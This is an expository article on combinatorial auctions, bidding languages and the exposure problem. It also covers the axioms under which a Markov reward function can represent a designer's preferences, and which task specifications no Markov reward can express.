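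This approach can fail when items exclude one another. In another of their examples, any single item is worth 1 and every other bundle is worth 0. For 20 items, a list of the valuable bundles has only 20 entries, but none of the 1,048,575 interaction terms is zero. They are 1 for single items, −2 for pairs, 3 for triples and so on, down to −20 for the full set. If the designer keeps only the single and pair terms, a bundle of *n* items scores *n*(2 − *n*). Single items still score highest, but all twenty together score −360 instead of 0, so an agent that maximises the expected score would put great effort into avoiding a small chance of collecting everything. The list can also be much longer than the expansion. If each item is worth 1 and the values add up, the list has over a million entries and the expansion has 20 terms.

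The pair terms also show how restrictive the gross substitutes property is. A lemma of Lehmann and colleagues implies that, under this property, the two largest pair terms among any three items must be equal. The pair terms are −2, −2 and −3 in the unit-demand row of the first table, which meets this condition, and 0, −2 and −2 in the fourth row, which does not. With three or more items, a valuation drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore has zero probability of satisfying gross substitutes, but it can have a positive probability of being submodular.

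A valuation can be short to describe but hard to optimise. Conitzer, Sandholm and Santi (2005), in *Combinatorial Auctions with K-Wise Dependent Valuations*, prove that when bidders' valuations include pairwise interactions between items, dividing the items to maximise total value is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

### One price per item

A list of prices, one per item, is an additive score for bundles. Whether such prices can guide every item to the right buyer depends on the buyers' valuations. *Job Matching, Coalition Formation, and Gross Substitutes* (Kelso and Crawford, 1982) models firms that compete for workers, with salaries as the prices, and shows that an equilibrium exists if each firm treats workers as gross substitutes. In an auction, this means there are prices at which every bidder can take a favourite bundle without two bidders claiming the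 same item. Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti later proved a near converse, that for any valuation without the gross substitutes property, one can find rivals with unit demand such that no suitable prices exist.

Equilibrium prices may not exist when a bidder treats items as complements. Suppose one bidder values a pair of items at 3 and either alone at 0, while a rival values one item, or both, at 2. Equilibrium prices always lead to the allocation with the greatest total value, so the first bidder would have to get both items. Each item's price must then be at least 2 to keep the rival from wanting it. But at those prices the pair costs at least 4, which is more than the first bidder is willing to pay.

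Blumrosen and Nisan's *Informational Limitations of Ascending Combinatorial Auctions* shows that when bidders may have any valuation, an auction with rising prices needs two features to always reach the best allocation. A bundle's price must be able to differ from the sum of its items' prices, and different bidders must be able to face different prices.

### The exposure problem

The usual format for selling spectrum is the simultaneous multiple round auction, which Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson developed, in part with Preston McAfee, for the US sale of 1994. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), selling all the frequencies at once makes sense because they complement each other technically and geographically. All licences are open for bidding at the same time, over repeated rounds, but in the basic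 version each bid is for a single licence.

When items are sold separately, a bidder who needs a pair risks paying for only half of it, which economists call the exposure problem. Suppose a company values two licences at 10 together and 2 each alone, and wins the first at a price of 4. A rival then pushes the price of the second up to 7. If the company stops, it has paid 4 for something worth 2. If it continues, it pays 11 for a pair worth 10, which is the smaller loss. Meng and Gunay (2017), in *Exposure problem in multi-unit auctions*, likewise find that such a bidder can lose money even after winning every licence it wanted. The bidder could instead drop out early, but it might then miss a pair it could have afforded. A single bid of 10 for the pair would avoid both risks.

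Bulow, Levin and Milgrom (2009), in *Winning Play in Spectrum Auctions*, trace the problem to uncertainty about final prices, since a bidder who knew them could decide at the outset whether to buy the whole bundle. They advised SpectrumCo, a consortium of cable companies, in a 2006 US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auction of 1,122 licences to use the country's airwaves. As a new entrant, SpectrumCo needed coverage in every major city. Its advisers forecast final prices from the total of all bids, which tends to level off early, near the bidders' combined budgets. SpectrumCo won licences covering 91% of the population for less than $2.4 billion. At the prices the large incumbents paid, the same spectrum would have cost over $3.5 billion. A rival consortium of satellite companies left early with nothing.

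Two years later, in Auction 73, the FCC offered 1,099 licences and allowed package bids in one group of them, the C Block. Verizon Wireless won C Block licences covering the whole country except Alaska. In *License Complementarity and Package Bidding*, Xiao and Yuan (2019) used bids from the same auction's B Block, which had no packages, to estimate how much value licences gain from being held together. They inferred this from bidders who started bidding on a licence after its price had risen. The licence alone was now a worse deal, so it must have gained value from the other licences the bidder now expected to win. They estimated the total complementarity of nationwide coverage at about $0.87 billion for one megahertz of spectrum.

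In their simulations, package bids work best when bidders can also bid on single licences. In their example of what goes wrong otherwise, one company values licence A at $10 million and B at $2 million, another has the opposite values, and each would gain an extra $5 million from holding both. If the licences are sold separately, each goes to the company that values it more, and together they produce $20 million of value, compared with $17 million if they are sold only as a package.

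### OR bids and XOR bids

When an auctioneer accepts bids on packages, bidders need a way to write down what they want. Nisan's *Bidding and Allocation in Combinatorial Auctions* compares several notations for this, each built from bids that name a set of items and a price.

If a bidder joins bids with OR, the auctioneer may accept any of them that share no items and charge the sum. This works well for complements, since a bidder for a two-volume dictionary can offer 1 for each volume OR 5 for the pair. OR bids can represent exactly those valuations in which two separate bundles are always worth at least as much together as apart. They fail for someone who would pay $10 for a red shirt or a blue one but no more for both, because the auctioneer could accept both bids and charge $20.

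If the bidder joins the bids with XOR, the auctioneer may accept at most one, so a bundle is worth the highest bid it satisfies. This expresses the exclusion directly, and under free disposal XOR bids can represent every valuation. However, the list of bids can be much longer, because the values of separate bids no longer add up. A bidder who values each of 20 items at 1, regardless of which others they get, can express this with 20 OR bids but needs over a million XOR bids, one per bundle.

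Endriss (2009) points out in *Bidding Languages* that XOR bids, as usually read, cannot express that adding an item makes a bundle worse, which matters for the two medicines. Suppose someone bids 7 for *a* XOR 5 for *a* and *b* together, because *b* does harm. The auctioneer can still hand over both items and charge 7, since any bundle that contains *a* satisfies the first bid. To express the harm, each bid must refer to exactly the items it names. Bids of 1 for *a* XOR 1 for *b* then reproduce the exclusion designer's preferences completely, because the pair appears in no bid and is worth 0.

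Combining OR and XOR can greatly reduce the number of bids needed to express a valuation. Suppose ten items are red and ten are blue, and a bidder wants as many as possible of one colour. Joining the reds with OR, joining the blues with OR, and putting XOR between the two groups takes 20 bids. Joining XOR groups with OR instead takes about two thousand. OR alone can also imitate XOR if the bidder adds the same imaginary item to two bids. The bids then overlap, so the auctioneer cannot accept both. The first purchase uses up the imaginary item, and an agent that collects real items one at a time needs some memory to do the same job.

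Even with such tokens, some simple preferences require very long bids. A bidder who needs at least ten of the 20 items, and does not care which, must submit a separate bid for each of the 184,756 sets of ten. A rule that counts items could express the same preference in one line. For similar reasons, Boutilier and Hoos propose logical formulas as bids in *Bidding Languages for Combinatorial Auctions*. Nisan considers letting bidders submit computer programs, but he sees no hope of an algorithm that could allocate items sensibly based on such bids.

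No notation can describe every preference briefly. If each non-empty bundle of 20 items can be worth either 0 or 1, there are 2 to the power 1,048,575 possible valuations. There are not enough descriptions shorter than 1,048,575 bits to give each valuation its own, so at least one valuation needs a description as long as a list of every bundle's value. A shorter description is possible only when the preferences follow a pattern, such as items interacting only in pairs or a value that depends only on how many items the agent has.

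## Axioms under which a reward function reproduces a preference

A reinforcement learning agent collects its bundle one step at a time, so its reward has to match preferences over whole histories and over lotteries on them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that expected utility can represent preferences over lotteries on any kind of outcome if those preferences satisfy four axioms. Bowling and colleagues apply these axioms to histories and add a fifth, which allows the utility of a history to be split into rewards for single steps. Preferences with complementarities or exclusions are compatible with the first four axioms but can conflict with the fifth.

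### The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Let *A*, *B* and *C* be any lotteries over finite histories, and let *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* be the lottery that gives *A* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise.

- Completeness: the designer can compare any two lotteries, as with bundles.
- Transitivity: these comparisons never run in a circle.
- Independence: *A* is at least as good as *B* exactly when *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C* is at least as good as *pB* + (1 − *p*)*C*, for any *p* strictly between 0 and 1.
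- Continuity: if *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* is at least as good as *C*, then for some *p* the designer is indifferent between *B* and *pA* + (1 − *p*)*C*.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function ranks every lottery by its expected utility. Continuity makes this utility measurable. The designer with the padlock and key has a utility of 3 for the pair, 0 for having nothing and −1 for either item alone. Having nothing is therefore exactly as good as a lottery with a 1/4 chance of the pair and a 3/4 chance of a single item, since 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × (−1) = 0. If a single item scores 0 and the pair scores 1, having nothing scores 1/4, the chance of the pair in that lottery. These scores are the designer's original utilities on a different scale.

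Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence by imagining that someone has already tossed the coin but not yet revealed the result. If it landed on *C*, the choice between *A* and *B* makes no difference. Otherwise, the designer is simply choosing between *A* and *B*, and should choose as they would have without the coin.

The independence axiom allows items to interact. *A* and *C* are alternatives, so the designer never gets both and they cannot complement each other. A padlock and a key in the same history are part of a single outcome, which can have any utility. All three designers therefore satisfy the four axioms. If each reward could depend on the whole history, these axioms alone would be enough for a reward function to reproduce a preference.

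### Temporal γ-indifference

The fifth axiom concerns what happens to preferences when one more step comes first. A transition *t* is one observation together with the agent's action, and *t*·*A* is the lottery *A* with *t* added to the front of every history. The axiom says that adding *t* shrinks all differences in value between possible futures by the same factor, γ(*t*):

*u*(*t*·*A*) − *u*(*t*·*B*) = γ(*t*) · [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)].

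Bowling and colleagues call this temporal γ-indifference and state it without mentioning utility. Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by 1 + γ(*t*) turns the equation into an indifference between two lotteries. One gives *t*·*A* with probability 1/(1 + γ(*t*)) and *B* otherwise. The other gives *t*·*B* with the same probability and *A* otherwise. If γ(*t*) is 1, both are fair coin flips, so the designer does not care which of the two futures *t* delays, even if one is far better. γ(*t*) may differ between transitions, but it must lie between 0 and 1 and cannot depend on *A* or *B*.

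The theorem follows in a few lines. Let ε be the empty history, and set *u*(ε) = 0, which is harmless because a utility's constant is arbitrary. Let *r*(*t*) be the utility of the history that consists of *t* alone. Putting ε in place of *B* gives *u*(*t*·*A*) − *r*(*t*) = γ(*t*) · *u*(*A*), or

*u*(*t*·*A*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) · *u*(*A*).

Conversely, if this recursion holds, subtracting the equation for *B* from the equation for *A* cancels *r*(*t*) and leaves the axiom. The five axioms therefore hold exactly when a reward and a discount for each transition reproduce the designer's preferences. The reward is unique except for its unit.

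Over three steps, the recursion gives *r*(*t*₁) + γ(*t*₁)*r*(*t*₂) + γ(*t*₁)γ(*t*₂)*r*(*t*₃). This is a return, except that the discount can vary from one step to the next. A constant discount below 1 gives the usual discounted return, a discount of 1 gives a plain sum, and a discount of 0 ends an episode by removing all later rewards.

A designer whose preferences satisfy the axioms needs to answer relatively few questions. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the break-even probabilities for each transition, taken once and taken twice in a row. These give the utilities *u*(*t*) = *r*(*t*) and *u*(*t*·*t*) = (1 + γ(*t*)) · *r*(*t*), which together determine the discount γ(*t*) whenever the reward isn't zero. The work grows slightly faster than the number of transitions, whereas the number of histories grows exponentially with their length.

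Comparing policies that run forever requires one more convention. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, beyond some number of steps, the histories it has produced so far are always at least as good as the other's. Abel and Ho call this a natural view, but only one of several. The convention ignores any earlier period, however long, in which the preference switched between the two policies.

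### Memorylessness, additivity and multipliers above 1

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive almost the same formula from an axiom that is easier to judge. The axiom, memorylessness, requires that for any futures *A* and *B* that can follow *t*, *A* is at least as good as *B* exactly when *t*·*A* is at least as good as *t*·*B*. Then *u*(*t*·*A*) ranks futures in the same order as *u*(*A*), so by von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result, the two differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. The constant is the reward *r*(*t*), and the factor *m*(*t*) multiplies the utility of everything that follows.

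This multiplier must be positive and can exceed 1, whereas the discount in temporal γ-indifference ranges from 0 to 1. Bowling and colleagues state that their axiom becomes equivalent to memorylessness if γ(*t*) can be any non-negative number. But they assume in their proof that γ(*t*) is positive, and the equivalence fails without this assumption. If the multiplier is zero, the designer becomes indifferent between futures that they ranked before, which violates memorylessness.

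A plain sum of rewards requires a stronger axiom, additivity. Suppose that with probability *p* a history *h* occurs, followed by *A* or *B*, and that otherwise something unrelated happens, *C* or *D*. Additivity says that if

*p*(*h*·*A*) + (1 − *p*)*C* is at least as good as *p*(*h*·*B*) + (1 − *p*)*D*,

then the same must hold after replacing *h* on both sides with any other history that leads to the same state. Because *C* and *D* can differ, the comparison weighs the gap between *A* and *B* against a fixed gap elsewhere. The past may therefore change neither which future the designer prefers nor by how much, which forces every multiplier to equal 1.

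Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already derived the positive multiplier from seven axioms, four of them von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Pitis assumes that preferences don't depend on the past. The main addition to those four is dynamic consistency, which requires the designer to rank the plans that could follow an action the same way before and after the agent takes it. Another axiom, horizon continuity, requires that the far future eventually stop mattering.

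In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with a low path worth 100, a middle path worth 0 and a high path worth 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Pitis assigns utilities to several routes that include jumps and shows that no reward with a fixed discount below 1 reproduces all of these utilities if the state is just the current path. At a discount of 0.9, rewards that fit the best policy put two of the paths in the wrong order. The utilities are still consistent with all seven axioms.

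In earlier economic work, Meyer and Epstein found the same recursion but concluded that no multiplier can exceed 1. If a step doubled the value of whatever followed, repeating it before a valuable future would increase utility without limit, contradicting their assumption that utilities are bounded. Pitis replies that a designer need not have preferences about impossible sequences, such as a chess game in which a player opens with the same pawn move three times. The agent at the shelves can likewise take item *a* only once, so a large multiplier for taking it does not make utility unbounded.

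Large multipliers can cause problems when steps repeat. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) describes an environment with one state and two actions. The safe action has a reward of 10 and a multiplier of 0.5, so always choosing it is worth 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. The risky action has a reward of −25 and a multiplier of 2, and the best policy never takes it. But many learning algorithms use a softmax policy, which favours better actions but gives every action some probability. If such a policy is random enough, the equation for its value has no finite solution, because the occasional doublings outweigh the losses. Horizon continuity rules this case out.

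### The multiplier each designer would need

At the shelves, suppose that leaving an item is a neutral step, with a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. The recursion then gives *u*(both) = *u*(*a*) + γ · *u*(*b*), where γ belongs to the step of taking *a*. Since having neither item is worth 0 in every row,

γ = [*u*(both) − *u*(*a*)] / *u*(*b*).

The numerator is what item *b* adds for an agent that has *a*, and the denominator is what *b* adds for an agent with nothing.

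| | *a* alone | *b* alone | both | γ | additivity | memorylessness | temporal γ-indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated items | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Two umbrellas | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | no | yes | yes |
| Pure substitutes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | no | yes |
| Mild complements | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | no | yes | no |
| Exclusion | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | no | no | no |
| Strict complements | −1 | −1 | 3 | −4 | no | no | no |

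A negative multiplier reverses preferences about the future, so exclusion and strict complements violate memorylessness. Mild complements change only the strength of a preference, but this still violates additivity. For example, suppose one fair coin flip gives *b* alone or neither item, and another gives neither item or *a* alone. Both have an expected utility of 0.5, so the designer is indifferent. If the agent has instead already taken *a* in the branch where it reaches shelf *b*, the first flip becomes both items or neither, worth 2.5, and the second becomes *a* alone in either case, worth 1. The designer now prefers the first flip, but additivity would require continued indifference.

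The multiplier of 4 depends on treating "leave" as neutral. The designer could instead set the discount to 1/4 for leaving *a* and 1 for taking it, and raise the reward for taking *b* to 4. The four bundles would then have the right utilities, 0, 1, 1 and 5, without any discount above 1. But in a run that started at shelf *b*, the second volume alone would be worth 4 instead of 1. The four bundles determine only the ratio between the discounts for taking and leaving *a*. This adjustment cannot help with exclusion or strict complements, because the ratio of two nonnegative discounts is never negative.

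Pure substitutes satisfy temporal γ-indifference, but a discount of zero, meant to cancel the reward for a second substitute, also cancels all later rewards. Suppose an agent passes two shelves with an umbrella on each, then a third with a sandwich worth 5, and having one umbrella is worth 1, the same as having both. If taking either umbrella has a discount of zero, an agent that takes one gets a total of 1, even if it also takes the sandwich. It does better to leave both umbrellas and take the sandwich for 5.

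A fixed discount can still make the right policy optimal. Pitis (2019) sets the reward for each action to the value of taking it and then acting optimally, minus the discounted value of the next state. With no discounting, this gives the dictionary's first volume a reward of 5 − 1 = 4 and the second a reward of 1. Taking both has a return of 5, as it should, but taking only the first has a return of 4, although the designer values it at 1. Pitis warns that the construction can reverse preferences between suboptimal policies.

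### One constant for every pair

The sandwich points to a more general limit. Bowling and colleagues do not state it, but it follows from their recursion. Suppose the agent can meet the items in any order, and the designer cares only about what it ends up with. Taking *a* and then *b* must then be worth as much as taking *b* and then *a*:

*r*(*a*) + γ(*a*)*r*(*b*) = *r*(*b*) + γ(*b*)*r*(*a*).

If neither reward is zero, collecting terms and dividing by *r*(*a*)*r*(*b*) gives

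[γ(*a*) − 1] / *r*(*a*) = [γ(*b*) − 1] / *r*(*b*).

The left-hand side depends only on *a* and the right-hand side only on *b*. Comparing *a* with a third item gives the same left-hand side again, so the ratio must be one constant, *c*, for all items. Then γ(*a*) = 1 + *c*·*r*(*a*), and

*u*(both) = *r*(*a*) + *r*(*b*) + *c*·*r*(*a*)·*r*(*b*).

This is Keeney and Raiffa's multiplicative utility, and the multipliers in the table are its factors 1 + *c*·*u*ᵢ. An item with zero reward also fits the formula, because its multiplier must be 1 if any other item has a non-zero reward.

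When order doesn't matter, a variable discount therefore adds only one constant, *c*, to a plain sum of rewards. For the dictionary, *c* must be 3. If the agent also finds an umbrella worth 1, the same constant makes the umbrella and one volume worth 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, although the two are unrelated. Setting *c* to zero would correct that total but remove the complementarity between the volumes.

Such a reward also cannot make one pair of items complements and another pair exclusive. Exclusion between two items that are each worth having requires a negative multiplier, which neither version of the recursion allows. Even if negative multipliers were allowed, the reward could not represent both kinds of pair among items that are all worth having alone, because every pair's interaction term would have the same sign as *c*.

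If the shelves always come in the same order, this argument does not apply, and each item can have its own multiplier. But that multiplier still scales the value of everything later by the same factor. A first volume that makes the second four times as valuable also makes every later umbrella and sandwich four times as valuable.

### Rational demands and requirements of the format

Someone who violates an axiom might be making a mistake, or might have a reasonable goal that a reward cannot represent. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give a reason for assuming memorylessness. In a Markov world, the present state contains all the information needed to predict the future, so it seems natural that it should also contain all the information needed to compare futures. But prediction and evaluation can require different information. A nurse may know exactly what a second medicine does to a patient who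 has taken the first and still need to check whether this patient has taken it, so ignoring the past would be a mistake here.

Exclusion doesn't make a designer inconsistent over time, either. Someone is inconsistent over time if they prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but take the $100 when day 100 arrives. The designer with the exclusion preferences favors the plan "take *a*, then leave *b*" both at the start and at shelf *b*.

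*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) studies the preferences of someone who chooses how much to consume in each of finitely many periods. These preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and dynamically consistent, but they need not be memoryless, since they may depend on everything that has happened so far. Under some further conditions, the value of a plan can still be computed backwards from the last period, using the history in place of the current state.

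This suggests that memorylessness and temporal γ-indifference mainly describe a format in which the reward depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues introduce their axiom to get this format. Pitis (2019) says that independence from the past can be viewed as a constraint on how engineers build agents, since many agents act only on their current input. Economists had stated the same assumption openly long before. *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) lists "the absence of intertemporal complementarity" among the postulates from which impatience follows.

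The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are easier to defend as requirements of rationality, though some are easier to defend than others. Bowling and colleagues say that no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences, and few people would defend a cycle in their own preferences once they noticed it. Continuity is more doubtful, because it rules out giving one aim absolute priority over another.

Completeness requires a preference or indifference between any two lotteries. Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference from having no preference, and mention justice and mercy as virtues that may not be comparable. A small improvement to one option can reveal the difference. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will choose whichever offers slightly more money, but someone who cannot compare a career in music with one in law may find the choice no easier after a small raise. The designer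 of a hospital robot may have no view on how much privacy patients should give up to prevent one fall. A scalar reward gives every lottery a number, so the robot will act on a ranking that its designer never had. Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962, but one number per outcome cannot show which comparisons are missing.

Fairness is a reason to doubt independence. Suppose a parent has one treat and two children, and is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben, but would rather toss a coin than do either. This violates independence, which requires a coin toss between two equally good outcomes to be exactly as good as each of them. The parent could reply that the toss is part of the outcome, so that "Ann wins the toss and gets the treat" is a different history from "Ann gets the treat". This preserves independence but violates memorylessness,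 because who should get the treat then depends on how the coin landed, and a reward for the latest step can take that into account only if the coin is still visible. Constraints on an expected total and penalties on the variance of the return also conflict with independence.

Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have documented many ways in which people's choices violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues do not regard this as an objection, because having a goal is different from pursuing it well, and their theorem requires only that goals can be expressed rationally. This is a good reply when people would correct their choices on reflection, but it is less convincing for the parent, who may understand independence perfectly and still want to toss the coin. Pitis (2019) is more cautious and does not argue for the four axioms, except for the requirement that nobody strictly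 prefer each of two options to the other.

Pitis (2026) instead applies independence only to chance events in the environment and uses other axioms for the agent's own choices. Algorithms that use softmax policies often add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. With two actions worth 10 each and a standard setting of the bonus, the agent values the choice between them at 10 + ln 2, or about 10.7. If independence also covered the agent's own randomness, the value would have to be the average, 10. Under Pitis's axioms, the bonus represents the value of keeping options open, and the designer decides whether the agent should care about that.

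One of those other axioms requires the relative probability of two actions to stay the same whatever else is available, which creates its own problem with substitutes. If a language model chooses among eleven equally good replies and ten are paraphrases of each other, the one distinct reply gets a probability of only about 9%. Pitis recommends grouping similar actions in such cases.

Narrowing the scope of independence does not let a sum of separate rewards represent mild complements. The narrower axiom no longer determines the value of a policy under which the agent tosses a coin at each shelf. But Pitis keeps independence for lotteries in which a coin toss in the environment decides which fixed plan the agent carries out, so the comparison of coin flips over the four bundles still rules out such a sum.

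## Sets of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can single out

Matching a designer's preferences over every lottery is a demanding test for a reward. Many designers only want to separate good behaviour from bad in one known environment. Abel and colleagues study this narrower problem. In their setup, Alice has a task in mind, and Bob is an agent that maximises whatever Markov reward she gives it. The environment has finitely many states and actions, and Alice can't change its discount.

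### Three ways to state a task

Alice can state her task as a set of acceptable policies, in which case every other deterministic policy is unacceptable. She can instead give a partial order on policies, which compares some pairs but not others, or a partial order on trajectories, which are histories of a fixed length. A trajectory order suits goals with fallbacks, such as reaching the exit safely within thirty steps or, failing that, the hallway within twenty.

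A reward realises an order on policies if the policies' expected returns from the start state agree with all of Alice's comparisons. For an order on trajectories, the returns of the individual trajectories must agree with her comparisons.

Sets of acceptable policies come in two versions. In the equal version, all acceptable policies must have the same expected return, and every other policy must have a lower one. In the range version, acceptable policies may have different expected returns, as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable policy.

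The two versions differ in a small example. Suppose an agent starts in a left state and alternates between left and right, whatever it does. In each state it chooses action 1 or action 2. The four policies are named by their left action and then their right action, so "12" takes action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right. Alice accepts every policy except 22.

If action 1 has a reward of 1, action 2 has a reward of 0 and the discount is 0.9, the policies 11, 12, 21 and 22 have returns of about 10, 5.3, 4.7 and 0. These returns satisfy the range version, but no reward satisfies the equal version. If 11 and 12 tie, the choice on the right does not affect the return, and if 11 and 21 tie, neither does the choice on the left. Policy 22 must then tie with the other three.

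### The exclusive choice

Suppose Alice accepts only the policies 12 and 21, so Bob must use each action in exactly one state. This has the same structure as wanting exactly one of the two items on the shelves.

Let *n*ₗ and *n*ᵣ be the discounted numbers of visits to the left and right states. They are the same for every policy, because Bob's actions do not affect where he goes. If *r*ₗ(*i*) and *r*ᵣ(*j*) are the rewards for taking action *i* on the left and action *j* on the right, the return of policy *ij* is

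*V*(*ij*) = *n*ₗ·*r*ₗ(*i*) + *n*ᵣ·*r*ᵣ(*j*).

Adding up the returns in pairs gives

*V*(12) + *V*(21) = *V*(11) + *V*(22),

since each side contains all four rewards once, with the same weights. If 12 and 21 are both optimal, the left side is twice the highest possible return. Neither 11 nor 22 can exceed that return, so both must equal it, and the two unwanted policies are optimal too. The range version fails for the same reason, because 12 and 21 can't both beat 11 and 22 if the two sums are equal.

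The result also holds in environments where actions affect movement, although the number of visits to each state then depends on the policy. Suppose first that 12 and 21 each visit both states. An optimal policy must take a best action in every state it visits, meaning an action that gives the highest return if the agent acts optimally afterwards. If 12 is optimal, action 1 is a best action on the left and action 2 is a best action on the right. If 21 is also optimal, the other two actions are best actions too, so all four policies are optimal. If instead 12 never visits the right state, it ties with 11, which differs from it only there. In the same way, 21 ties with 22 if it never visits the right state. Abel and colleagues likewise conclude that changing the discount or the rules of movement cannot make this task expressible.

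In any environment where every policy visits every state, a policy is optimal exactly when it takes a best action in each state, so any combination of best actions is optimal. A set of acceptable policies therefore has a reward in the equal sense only if it contains every combination of the actions it permits in each state. If it does, a reward of 0 for every permitted action and −1 for every other action realises it.

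The same independence between states makes Markov rewards easy to compute with. Abel and Ho think this ease has mattered more in the history of rewards than what Markov rewards can express.

### Always moving in the same direction

If Alice accepts 11 and 22 instead, she wants Bob's two choices to match, which makes them complementary. With a utility of 1 for acceptable policies and 0 for the others, the interaction term is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, compared with 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 for the exclusive choice. The same equation shows that no Markov reward can single out this set.

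Abel and colleagues give a larger example, a grid in which the agent must always move in the same direction. The state is the agent's position, and the four acceptable policies are always up, always down, always left and always right. Suppose the grid has nine squares and the agent may start in any of them. If a Markov reward makes all four policies optimal, every direction is a best action in every square, so all 4⁹ = 262,144 policies are optimal, including those that change direction from one square to the next.

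The agent's starting position affects whether a reward can express the task. If the agent always starts in the bottom-left corner, it can reach the square above only by going up, so being in that square shows that it went up. Alice could then penalise any turn there. A reward can therefore express the task from this corner, as long as Alice judges policies only by the moves they actually make.

In a plain-language account of their paper, Abel and colleagues give the example of going all the way around a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Both routes pass through every square of the loop, so the agent's current square does not show which way it was going. If a reward makes both routes optimal on a loop of eight squares, moving in either direction is optimal from every square. This gives 2⁸ = 256 optimal policies, including some that step back and forth between two squares forever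 instead of going around.

### States the agent never reaches

In the other kind of counterexample, mentioned earlier, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. For instance, Alice might accept policy 21 but not 22, even though Bob never leaves the left state under either.

Bowling and colleagues do not think a reward ought to represent this preference. In their framework, preferences between policies come from preferences between the histories they produce. Policies 21 and 22 produce the same histories with the same probabilities, so Alice must be indifferent between them. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) also excludes such cases, by requiring that no acceptable policy have the same expected discounted visits to each state and action as an unacceptable one.

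Alice might still care about the right state if it represents an emergency that has never happened. She could then give Bob a small probability of starting there, and the two policies would produce different histories and usually different returns. Her concern is reasonable, but it is a preference about an environment in which emergencies can occur.

Bowling and colleagues accept the exclusive choice as a genuine preference between histories. No Markov reward can express it, they argue, because it violates temporal γ-indifference. After action 1 on the left, Alice prefers action 2 on the right, but after action 2 on the left she prefers action 1. As with exclusion on the shelves, this reversal would require a negative discount, which the axiom rules out. A Markov reward can express the preference if the state on the right records what Bob did on the left.

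### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues can compute whether a suitable reward exists for a given environment and task. A policy's expected return is a sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. These weights depend only on the policy and the environment, so each of Alice's requirements is a linear equation or inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, can solve these requirements together.

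For the equal version, the algorithm computes the weights for each acceptable policy and for the fringe, which is Abel and colleagues' term for the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. A linear program then finds the rewards that maximize a margin ε, subject to all acceptable policies having equal returns and every fringe policy having a return at least ε lower. If ε is positive, the algorithm returns those rewards; otherwise it reports that no suitable rewards exist. Only the sign of ε matters, because multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the margin by ten.

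Comparing acceptable policies with only the fringe saves a lot of computation. With ten states and four actions there are over a million policies, but each has only 30 neighbours. The fringe is enough because any policy can be turned into any optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the return. If some optimal policy were unacceptable, a series of such changes from an acceptable policy would reach a fringe policy without losing any return, which would violate the constraints. All optimal policies are therefore acceptable. A series that starts at an unacceptable policy must then include a fringe policy on its way to the optimum, so the starting policy is no better than that fringe policy and worse than every acceptable one.

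For the exclusive choice, the fringe consists of 11 and 22. The constraints are *V*(12) = *V*(21), *V*(11) + ε ≤ *V*(12) and *V*(22) + ε ≤ *V*(12). Adding the two inequalities and applying the equality gives *V*(11) + *V*(22) + 2ε ≤ *V*(12) + *V*(21). Since the two sums of returns are equal, ε can't be positive, and the algorithm returns that no reward exists.

Miura's condition for the range version treats each policy's weights as the coordinates of a point. A reward and a threshold can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies exactly when the smallest convex shape around the acceptable points does not touch the smallest convex shape around the unacceptable ones. In the back-and-forth environment, the midpoint between 12 and 21 is also the midpoint between 11 and 22, so the shapes touch. Miura shows that two rewards per step, each with a minimum total, can single out the same pair.

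The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the task, but the task itself can be enormous if Alice has to list thousands of acceptable policies. The method also needs rewards that can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that if rewards must come from a finite set of values, a version of the problem for policy orders is NP-hard. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests using negative answers from the algorithms to detect when the state leaves out information that the task requires.

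Abel and colleagues also tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that the linear program produces. They used a grid with a goal and a fire, in which the agent slips sideways on 35% of its moves. Under the two acceptable policies, which were extremely cautious, an agent next to the fire chooses a safe direction and relies on slips to make progress. The agent learned by Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Over 50 repetitions of 250 short runs, it quickly learned an acceptable policy from the computed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended slightly short of fully matching an acceptable policy, because that reward makes different policies optimal. The comparison doesn't show that the computed reward is better in general, since that reward was computed from the policies Alice had already marked as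 acceptable.

### One reward for several environments

Alice may not know which environment Bob will act in. If she has a list of possible environments with the same states and actions, she can combine their constraints into one linear program. Sometimes each environment has a suitable reward but no single reward works in all of them.

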